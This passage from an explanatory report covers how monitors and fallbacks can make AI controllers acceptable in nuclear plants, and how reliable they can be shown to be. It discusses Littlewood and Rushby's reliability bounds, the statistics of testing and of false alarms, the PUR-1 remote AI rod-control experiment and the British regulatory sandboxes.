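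Neural networks are likely to have this uneven pattern because, as Adelard notes, a trained component tends to perform better on inputs that are more common in its training data. Rare plant faults are therefore difficult for both the network and a monitor calibrated on the same plant records.

A monitor that works differently from the network can do better than this. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a later model by Littlewood and Miller, in which the situations that are difficult for one layer may not be difficult for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures how far the same situations are difficult for both layers. If a different 1% of situations is difficult for each layer in the example, they fail together only 0.2 times in a million, which is less often than if their failures were independent.

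Neither model provides numbers for a real plant. Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence on how difficulty varies, so they tried assumed patterns. An operator can use the theory to reject a calculation that simply multiplies two averages, but still has to measure how often the monitor misses the network's errors.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one kind of design. Their work grew out of the assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British pressurised water reactor, in the early 1990s. The plant has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system. Either can trip the reactor.

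The complex system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The simple system might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "perfect", meaning that its design will never cause a dangerous failure, however long the system operates. Assessors cannot be certain that the simple system is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it is not.

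The argument has three steps:

- If the simple system is perfect, it always works. Both systems can therefore fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
- To be cautious, assessors assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
- Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple system and does not vary from one demand to the next. A difficult demand can make the complex system more likely to fail, but it cannot make the simple system more likely to contain a design fault. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

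The result is an upper limit:

probability that both fail ≤ p(A) × p(B)

Here p(A) is the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and p(B) is the probability that the simple system is imperfect. If p(A) is 1 in 1,000 and p(B) is 1 in 100, the probability that both systems fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

This limit covers only design faults, so random hardware failures need their own calculation. It also assumes that the two systems share almost nothing and that assessors judged the two probabilities separately. Separate judgments are difficult to make, because an assessor who sees the complex system fail a test may begin to doubt whether anyone understood the requirements for either system.

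Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for shared causes and linked doubts, and suggest setting it at 1 in 100,000. This doubles the total in the example to 2 in 100,000. If both p(A) and p(B) were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the allowance would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

Claiming perfection also requires strong evidence, such as a very simple design and a computer-checked mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. A single failure in the final tests would disprove the claim. Littlewood and Rushby considered values of p(B) between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" system, whose chance of failure is so small that it makes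 no practical difference.

For a monitor that watches a continuously operating system, the limit becomes:

hazard frequency ≤ M + F × P

The limit on the hazard rate is M + F × P, where M is the rate of hazards from anything the AI and the monitor share, F is the AI's rate of unsafe outputs, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose F is 12 a year, P is 1 in 1,000, and a shared sensor causes a hazard once in 100 years. The limit is then 0.01 + 0.012 = 0.022 a year, or once in 45 years. Even a monitor that was certainly perfect could improve this only to once in 100 years, so the operator would gain more by giving the monitor its own sensor.

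A claim of perfection is especially useful when the AI's failure rate is unknown. A monitor that misses 1 unsafe command in 1,000 will eventually let one through if the AI fails often enough. If the monitor instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, there is a 99.9% chance that its design will never let one through, no matter how often the AI fails. But if the monitor has a design fault, hazards could be frequent, so the operator still needs an upper limit on the AI's failure rate to calculate how often hazards would occur.

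Few of the monitors available for AI components could support such a claim, though a speed limit or an interlock might. A detector known to miss some out-of-distribution inputs is certainly imperfect, so P is 1 and it gets no credit under the formula. A predictive filter might have fault-free software, but its plant model is never exact.

A perfect monitor can also check the wrong thing. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as designed, triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that assessors should judge separately how well the monitored quantity indicates danger.

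### What testing can prove

Engineers can support a monitor's failure probability by testing it on randomly chosen demands. If the true probability is p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need enough tests to reduce that chance to 1%:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.9999) = about 46,000

If each test is a 30-minute plant disturbance that runs in real time, 46,000 tests take one simulator about 2.6 years, or ten simulators about three months. A claim of 1 in 100,000 requires ten times as many tests. A single failure raises the requirement for 1 in 10,000 to about 66,000 tests, and correcting the fault restarts the count.

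Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to about 1 in 10,000, if the demands match real operation and engineers can reliably judge each result. The monitor's results are easier to judge than the network's, because a slow, detailed simulation can show whether a command the monitor accepted was safe.

Testing cannot show that a system under constant demand meets the required hazard rate. To show with 99% confidence that hazards occur less than once in 10,000 years, engineers would need 46,000 years of operation without a hazard. Winther and Fredriksen cite work from the early 1990s that reached the same conclusion for safety-critical software in general.

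Nuclear regulators therefore want other evidence too. In a common position that ONR publishes, regulators from several countries say that a safety assessment of software cannot rest only on verifying and testing the finished code, because the developers' methods also matter. A research report for ONR compared ways of estimating software reliability and concluded that no method was accurate enough alone.

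### How much nuclear practice lets an operator claim

Nuclear practice caps the reliability that an operator can claim, even for software that has never failed, because the evidence is limited. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly accept no claim better than about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands for any system. The recommended British limit for common-cause failures in civil nuclear systems is 1 in 100,000.

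The 2009 edition of IEC 61226, the international standard on safety classification, suggests claiming a probability of failure on demand no lower than about 1 in 10,000 for a single software-based system of the highest quality. This figure covers everything from the sensors to the actuated equipment, so it could not be claimed for a monitor that relied on one poor sensor, even if the monitor's software were perfect.

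Lower safety classes support weaker reliability claims. British guidance associates class 1 equipment with failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, class 2 with 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and class 3 with 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. A monitor with a category B function would normally be class 2, so its operator could expect to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at best.

US practice relies less on such figures. US guidance on digital safety systems does not accept numerical reliability goals as the only way to meet the regulations, so an applicant also has to show good design, separation and protection against common-cause failure. A good trial score alone would not get a monitor approved under either approach.

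These limits were set for conventional software, and a learned monitor would have difficulty meeting them. They also prevent an operator from offsetting a poor AI component by claiming an extremely optimistic figure for the monitor. If the operator can claim that the monitor fails to stop only 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands, and the plant's limit is one hazard in 1,000 years, the AI must issue no more than one unsafe command a year.

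### The price of false alarms

Designers can usually make a monitor miss fewer unsafe commands by making it more sensitive, but it then intervenes against more safe ones. Even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent unnecessary interventions. A rate of 1 in 10,000 checks gives about 53 a year (one a week) at one check a minute, and about 3,150 a year (nearly nine a day) at one check a second.

A typical power reactor has fewer than one unplanned trip a year. If each spurious intervention tripped the reactor, a monitor that checked once a minute would raise that number more than fiftyfold. To cause only one spurious trip in ten years, it could raise a false alarm in only about 1 in 5 million checks.

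Spurious trips are also a safety problem, because each one puts a demand on the shutdown and cooling systems. If one trip in a million led to core damage, fifty-three extra trips a year would cause it about once in 19,000 years. That risk could be greater than the one the monitor was meant to reduce.

A mild fallback makes false alarms much more tolerable. Suppose the network's 12 unsafe commands a year would each trip the reactor, and the monitor catches 90% of them. If 1 in 100 handovers to a conventional controller goes wrong and causes a trip, the plant has about 1.8 trips a year with one check a minute:

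- 1.2 from missed commands
- 0.5 from spurious handovers
- 0.1 from justified handovers

With one check per second and the same false-alarm rate, spurious handovers alone would cause about 32 trips a year, so removing the monitor would be better for the plant, and removing the AI as well would be better still.

Designers often try to reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the system responds. This helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because the noise and unusual operating conditions that cause them tend to persist. At one check a minute, three false alarms in a row would occur less than once in a million years if they were independent, but about seven times a year if each had a 50% chance of being followed by another.

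Littlewood and Rushby combine both kinds of error in one measure of risk:

risk = cost of a miss × rate of misses + cost of a false alarm × rate of false alarms

When a false alarm could be dangerous, they call for very strong evidence that the monitor will not raise one. If a false alarm only prompts a person to look, a modest claim about the false alarm rate is enough.

Suppressing false alarms can make a monitor miss a real problem. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft discarded its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. One of the main computers was sending correct commands that never reached the pumps, so it did not count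 as failed and the warning stayed off.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Researchers use three measures to compare monitors in trials. Each is a share of all the cases tested:

- Safety gain is the share in which the AI was wrong and the monitor rejected its output.
- Residual hazard is the share in which the AI was wrong and the monitor accepted its output.
- Availability cost is the share in which the AI was right and the monitor rejected its output.

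Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the AI's error rate without a monitor. A monitor can therefore have a low residual hazard just because the AI rarely fails, so comparing monitors fairly requires the same AI and test cases. Engineers divide the residual hazard by the AI's error rate to get the miss probability for the hazard formula.

The runway-detection study by Dario and colleagues used these measures. Per 1,000 images, some of its combinations of monitors performed as follows:

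| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct outputs rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Internal values only | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| Approach path and internal values | 74 | 127 | 203 |
| All three, including image properties | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Each added monitor rejected more correct outputs for each additional error it caught. The monitor of internal values rejected fewer than two correct outputs per error caught. Adding the image-property monitor to the other two caught 23 more errors but rejected 108 more correct outputs, or nearly five per error. With all three monitors, the probability of missing an error was still 105/202, or 52%, which is far too high for a safety claim.

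These measures treat every error as equally serious and don't show how often errors occur over time. An operator would have to combine them with the number of decisions a year and the consequences of each kind of error. The load-following study comes closer to what an operator needs because it counted how often the reactor's axial offset left its permitted range.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. They tested five monitors on a network that detects objects in car camera images. One monitor made random decisions, and the other four learned to predict errors from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. When they counted every missed object as an error, two of the learned monitors were no better than the random one.

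The team then counted only errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. Their own monitor, which uses human-readable rules, had an availability cost of only 3%, but its safety gain was zero. It avoided false alarms mainly by rarely intervening. The researchers conclude that it can improve safety without much loss of availability, but this result does not support the claim that it can improve safety.

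A monitor based on a neural network had the lowest residual hazard in the same test, but it rejected about 77% of all images. The percentages imply that it caught about 11 of 13 dangerous errors, whereas rejecting 77% of the images at random would have caught about 10.

The study's figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, because all five supervised the same network, but in the test that counted every missed object the total ranges from about 40% to 47%. Small differences between the monitors therefore mean little. The roughly 2,300 test images also produced only about a dozen dangerous errors, far too few to establish a miss probability for a safety case.

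## Tests on reactors and regulators' trial assessments

Most trials of monitor performance used simulators, cars or recorded images. In July 2026, three US institutions announced that a learned controller had adjusted the power of a real reactor. British regulators have worked through the arguments an operator would need, using AI applications that do not control a reactor.

### The PUR-1 experiment

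Dahm and colleagues tested their cross-checks on PUR-1, a research reactor in a pool of water under Purdue University's campus in Indiana. The reactor dates from 1962 and produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use. Purdue replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019. According to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), PUR-1 is the only reactor with fully digital instrumentation and control that has an NRC licence.

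The main account of the experiment is Idaho National Laboratory's press release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026). The laboratory worked with Purdue and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The control system linked the reactor to supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. It calculated movements for an auxiliary rod and sent them to Purdue through DeepLynx, the laboratory's data and control platform.

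The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Its task was to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments.

The auxiliary rod is separate from the reactor's three control rods. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment but not the July run. The rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and an electric actuator moves it on an aluminium arm. It changes the reactivity slightly by displacing some of the water that slows the neutrons.

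The auxiliary rod has its own controller and belongs to a test rig in the reactor pool. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way data link, and outside commands can reach only the test rig. A faulty or hacked model could therefore move the auxiliary rod but could not command the reactor's own rods.

### How the safety system could overrule the model

Idaho National Laboratory says that the reactor's own safety controls could always override the AI model. According to the published design, they could do so only by acting on the reactor's own rods. They could not block a command to the auxiliary rod, because the test rig operates independently of them.

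The limits at which they act are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for PUR-1, as amended up to December 2020. The normal operating level is at most 10 kilowatts. A setback is an automatic power reduction that comes before a trip:

| Measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of power increase | 6% a second | No further withdrawal of the reactor's own rods |
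| Rate of power increase | 8% a second | Setback |
| Rate of power increase | 15% a second | Trip |
| Power | 110% of the operating level, or 11 kilowatts at most | Setback |
| Power | 120% of the operating level, or 12 kilowatts at most | Trip |

High radiation readings also trip the reactor, as do buttons at the control console and in the hallway. The two rods that shut it down must reach the bottom within one second.

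The licence also limits the harm the auxiliary rod could do. All movable experiments together may change the reactivity by no more than 0.003, or 300 pcm. The licence defines a movable experiment as one meant to move in or near the core while the reactor is running, which appears to include the auxiliary rod. Theos and colleagues plot the rod's measured effect at each position but do not state its total worth, so 300 pcm is the safest figure to assume.

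If the model somehow added all 300 pcm at once while the reactor was at 10 kilowatts, the power would jump to about 17 kilowatts, well above the trip limit. About 0.75% of PUR-1's neutrons are delayed, so the power would rise by a factor of 0.0075 / 0.0045, or 1.67. The licence's safety analysis covers cases in which the first trip fails and the reactor trips only at 18 kilowatts. In those cases the fuel reaches about 43°C, well below its limit of 530°C.

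The trip would leave the auxiliary rod where it was, and the model could keep moving it. But the licence requires the reactor's own rods to make the reactor at least 1,000 pcm below critical, even if the strongest rod sticks outside the core. If the auxiliary rod then added 300 pcm, the reactor would still be at least 700 pcm below critical.

The experiment's safety therefore depended very little on the model. In the terms of Adelard's report for ONR, the plant could tolerate any failure of the AI.

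The most likely weak point is a shared measurement, because the model gets its power reading from the reactor's instruments. If one channel read 20% low, the model could hold the power at 12.5 kilowatts while the display showed 10. A second channel that was working correctly would trip the reactor at 12 kilowatts. The licence requires several power channels, so this protection should exist, but Theos and colleagues do not say which channel supplies the model.

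### Checks on the model's commands

Nothing published says that a separate monitor checked the model's commands in July. Purdue has developed a design that would do so. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, described it in a March presentation:

- One model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power, and others look for false or faulty sensor readings.
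- Fixed rules restrict which control actions the system may consider.
- A neural network forecasts how the reactor would respond to each remaining action.
- The system rules out any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit, scores the others and carries out the best.

This design combines an environment monitor with a safety filter. The fixed rules are the easiest part to verify. The filter is harder to justify because its forecasts come from a learned model. Chatzidakis lists tests with load following, extra sensor noise and a small false bias in the readings. A separate grant funded this work, and Idaho National Laboratory does not mention it in connection with the July run.

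Theos and colleagues describe another way to drive the auxiliary rod. A predictive controller plans the rod's path within limits on power, reactivity and the rate at which power changes. The plan and the check use the same reactor model, so these limits are not an independent monitor.

Errors in the reactor's digital twin may limit its use as the basis for a monitor. In a test over a full operating cycle, in which the power rose to 65% and returned to zero twice, the twin's estimates differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to possible errors in the calibration of the control rods and to errors that accumulate from one model to the next.

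An error of that size matters because only ten percentage points separate the normal operating level from a setback. If the twin predicted 105%, the true power could, with a typical error, be anywhere from 96% to 115%. A monitor based on these predictions would either miss some setbacks or block many harmless commands. It might do better with small adjustments at steady power, but the test did not measure those separately.

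The twin also includes an alarm that compares each new power reading with a prediction. In the team's example, the basic threshold gives a false alarm on 5% of checks, or 180 an hour at one check a second. The team therefore adds a margin to the threshold and suggests counting alarms over time. Like other statistical alarms, this one is suitable only for triggering a mild response.

### Delays and lost connections

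The digital twin has to keep up with a control system that updates once a second. In tests at PUR-1, encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took 390 milliseconds on average, which left 610 milliseconds for everything else. That was enough time to calculate power, reactivity and a three-dimensional map of the neutrons, but drawing the map sometimes took too long. Theos and colleagues do not report the delay over the much longer route through Virginia and Idaho.

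If measurements stop arriving, an estimator can predict the reactor's state from a physics model and correct its estimate when the data return. This works for short interruptions, but the estimator cannot detect a new disturbance in the meantime. If the power rose unexpectedly, the controller would continue to act on a prediction that the power was steady.

Commands may also stop reaching the rod. The rod's local controller could then hold the rod still, return it to a preset position or finish the last movement, but neither the press release nor the August paper specifies which. The controller's make is also uncertain, since the paper names a Schneider model and Chatzidakis's presentation shows a Siemens one.

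Holding the rod still, the obvious response when the connection fails, may not keep the power steady. The simplified reactor model used earlier to calculate the time budget leaves out temperature effects. In that model, if the connection fails at full operating power with 10 pcm of reactivity uncorrected, the power reaches the setback limit in little more than a minute. An operator on site would probably have time to correct it, but operators in a remote control room that had lost the same connection could not.

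The rod's ultrasonic position sensor also gave false readings while the team was developing the rig, because it picked up reflections from nearby objects. The team moved the sensor and averaged successive readings. Averaging reduces noise but delays the signal, so a monitor that compared the rod's position with its command would have to allow for the delay.

Several other basic facts about the July run are unpublished. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) adds no measurements to the press release. Neither source gives the run's exact date or length, the reactor's power or how steady it was, or the rod's speed and range. Neither reports whether the learned model did better than the ordinary control loop, or whether anything intervened.

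A test run without failures would be weak evidence about rare failures. An hour without an unsafe command would show, with 95% confidence, only that such commands occur less than three times an hour on average.

### What a 12-kilowatt reactor can show

Tests on PUR-1 expose a controller to problems that a simulator leaves out, including noisy sensors, gaps and outliers in the data, and an actuator that does not always move exactly as commanded. In the simulated load-following study, the networks received perfect measurements. A controller that works at PUR-1 has at least worked with the instruments, communication link and chain reaction of a real reactor.

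PUR-1 is much less useful for studying what happens after a monitor intervenes. A 3,000-megawatt power reactor produces 250,000 times PUR-1's licensed maximum power. Even after a long run at full power, PUR-1 would produce about 60 watts of decay heat a day after shutdown, compared with 15 megawatts in the power reactor. The pool cools the core by natural circulation, and the water at the fuel would begin to boil only at about 99 kilowatts, eight times the licensed maximum. A trip is therefore a complete fallback at PUR-1, whereas a power plant must still remove decay heat after a trip.

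PUR-1 also has no turbine or steam generators, and too little xenon builds up to affect the core much. The model moved one weak rod and did not have to coordinate rods, boron and feedwater.

The limit on the rod's worth may be the most useful feature to copy. At the NRC's figure of 10 pcm for each 1% of power, an AI component restricted to 50 pcm could trim a large reactor's power by about 5%. Conventional equipment would have to make larger changes, such as a reduction from 100% to 50%, which takes about 500 pcm. The plant would also need a limit on rod speed, because a sudden 50 pcm change at full power could still cause a trip.

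PUR-1 would be a good place to test monitors by causing faults deliberately. Researchers could freeze a sensor, cut the connection or send a bad rod command, then measure how often each monitor detected the fault and how long the fallback took. The reactor's large safety margins make such tests much easier to justify there than at a power plant.

### The British sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies work out how to justify a new technology before anyone applies to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste in England, piloted the method on two uses of AI in 2023. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a larger project that ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and repeats some lessons from the pilot.

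The pilot's participants found that AI systems can be very sensitive to new data, for instance when the noise level changes. They suggested combining several streams of data so that a small change in one matters less. They also recommended monitoring the AI for drift as equipment such as motors ages. This monitoring should follow written procedures and confirm that the AI still meets its requirements and is not inadvertently defeating other safety measures.

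The second project looked at two applications of AI outside reactor control. In the first, AI examines radiographs (X-ray or gamma-ray images) of welds for defects. In the second, it helps sort intermediate-level radioactive waste from low-level waste and estimate properties such as how sludge flows. The companies involved included Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield and the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station. Both applications use models that are trained on labelled examples and do not keep learning in service.

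The participants drafted parts of a mock assurance case for each application. Each case rested on three claims:

- The requirements for the system are defined well enough.
- The system meets them at the start.
- The system will continue to meet them.

For weld inspection, the first claim might specify the smallest crack the AI must find. Tests on welds with known defects would support the second. The third would have to cover changes such as a new X-ray machine or a different welding method. Participants discussed what evidence each claim would need and whether anyone was likely to have it. The exercise took place in workshops, and ONR reports no error rates for either application.

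Evidence for the second claim may be scarce because nuclear manufacturers produce few bad welds. As with a monitor, showing that the AI misses fewer than 1 in 100 defects requires about 300 examples, in this case defective welds. If one weld in 1,000 is defective, finding that many would take about 300,000 radiographs. ONR says developers should decide at the start whether artificial examples or data from other uses would be appropriate.

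The participants thought a model with one narrow task was easier to check than a general-purpose generative one. In weld inspection, a person can overrule the AI, but which of its errors they catch depends on which images they see. An inspector who looks only at the welds the AI has flagged will catch its false alarms but none of its misses. Checking every image would catch more misses but save little work. Checking a random 5% of the images the AI has passed would find only about 5% of the missed defects, but over time it would show how often the AI misses one.

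### What the participants concluded about monitoring and failure

The participants considered monitoring in operation more important for AI than for other components because AI depends so heavily on data. A planned upgrade or an unnoticed shift in the inputs can invalidate the original assurance. They thought operators should have a method for judging which changes affect the inputs, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on it, so that not every change requires a complete new validation.

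Theos and colleagues, the PUR-1 team, reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. They say that validating a model offline is not enough, because conditions can move beyond its training data. They recommend periodic checks against new measurements, with recalibration or retraining where necessary. The two groups' agreement is good evidence that the third claim needs continuing work after the AI enters service.

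The British participants also considered what happens when the AI is unavailable. If people must then step in to prevent harm, the safety case has to show that they will still have the necessary skills after years of relying on the AI. Operators need to understand how the AI can fail and to recognise when its output looks wrong.

ONR adds that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. For a control system, these might include a narrower range of permitted commands or an additional monitor. An operator would need evidence from service to relax them later. A few months without an alarm would not be enough if the plant had run only under normal conditions.

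ONR found no fundamental reason why the two applications would be incompatible with existing British regulation, though this is not a formal regulatory position and much depends on the detailed design. The project aimed partly to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and greater consequences, and ONR says it now sees signs that suitable architecture could make some of these uses acceptable.

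The sandboxes provide little evidence on how to overrule a reactor controller in time. A radiograph can wait for a second opinion, but a bad control rod command may have to be overruled within seconds. The findings about data, drift and operators' skills also apply to control systems, but how much time there is to intervene and which fallback to use would need to be studied in a separate sandbox.

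ONR also contributed to the first RegLab on AI, a similar international project organised by the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The US-based Electric Power Research Institute had coordinated an earlier international pilot of the approach.

### What plants use now

Working nuclear plants use AI mostly for document work and analysis. ONR notes that few AI systems are in operation yet, especially in support of safety-related functions. At Diablo Canyon in California, an assistant from the company Atomic Canyon searches the plant's technical documents, and suppliers now offer such assistants across the US fleet. Exelon, formerly the largest owner of US nuclear plants, trained a language model on old incident reports to identify how equipment fails.

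PUR-1 has a document assistant that answers questions about operator logs, procedures and the reactor's technical specifications. With each answer, it shows the passages it retrieved and a record of its reasoning. If it gave the trip limit as 8% a second, an operator could read the passage and see that 8% is the setback limit and 15% the trip limit. This check works because the operator has time to read and the answer does not directly change anything in the reactor. The operator would not see a relevant passage that the assistant had failed to retrieve.

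Other systems use AI to monitor the reactor without controlling it. For example, Idaho State University's digital twin of its AGN-201 research reactor identifies the reactor's state and detects anomalies. Good monitoring performance is weak evidence of how the same model would behave if its output moved a control rod, because its errors would then affect the measurements it received next.

ADANES, a Chinese proposal from July 2026, would apply AI to reactor control itself. Only tests can show how often a proposed safety layer would catch the AI's errors. Those tests would have to include the faults that matter most in a power plant, such as a misleading sensor reading or a fallback that starts too late.
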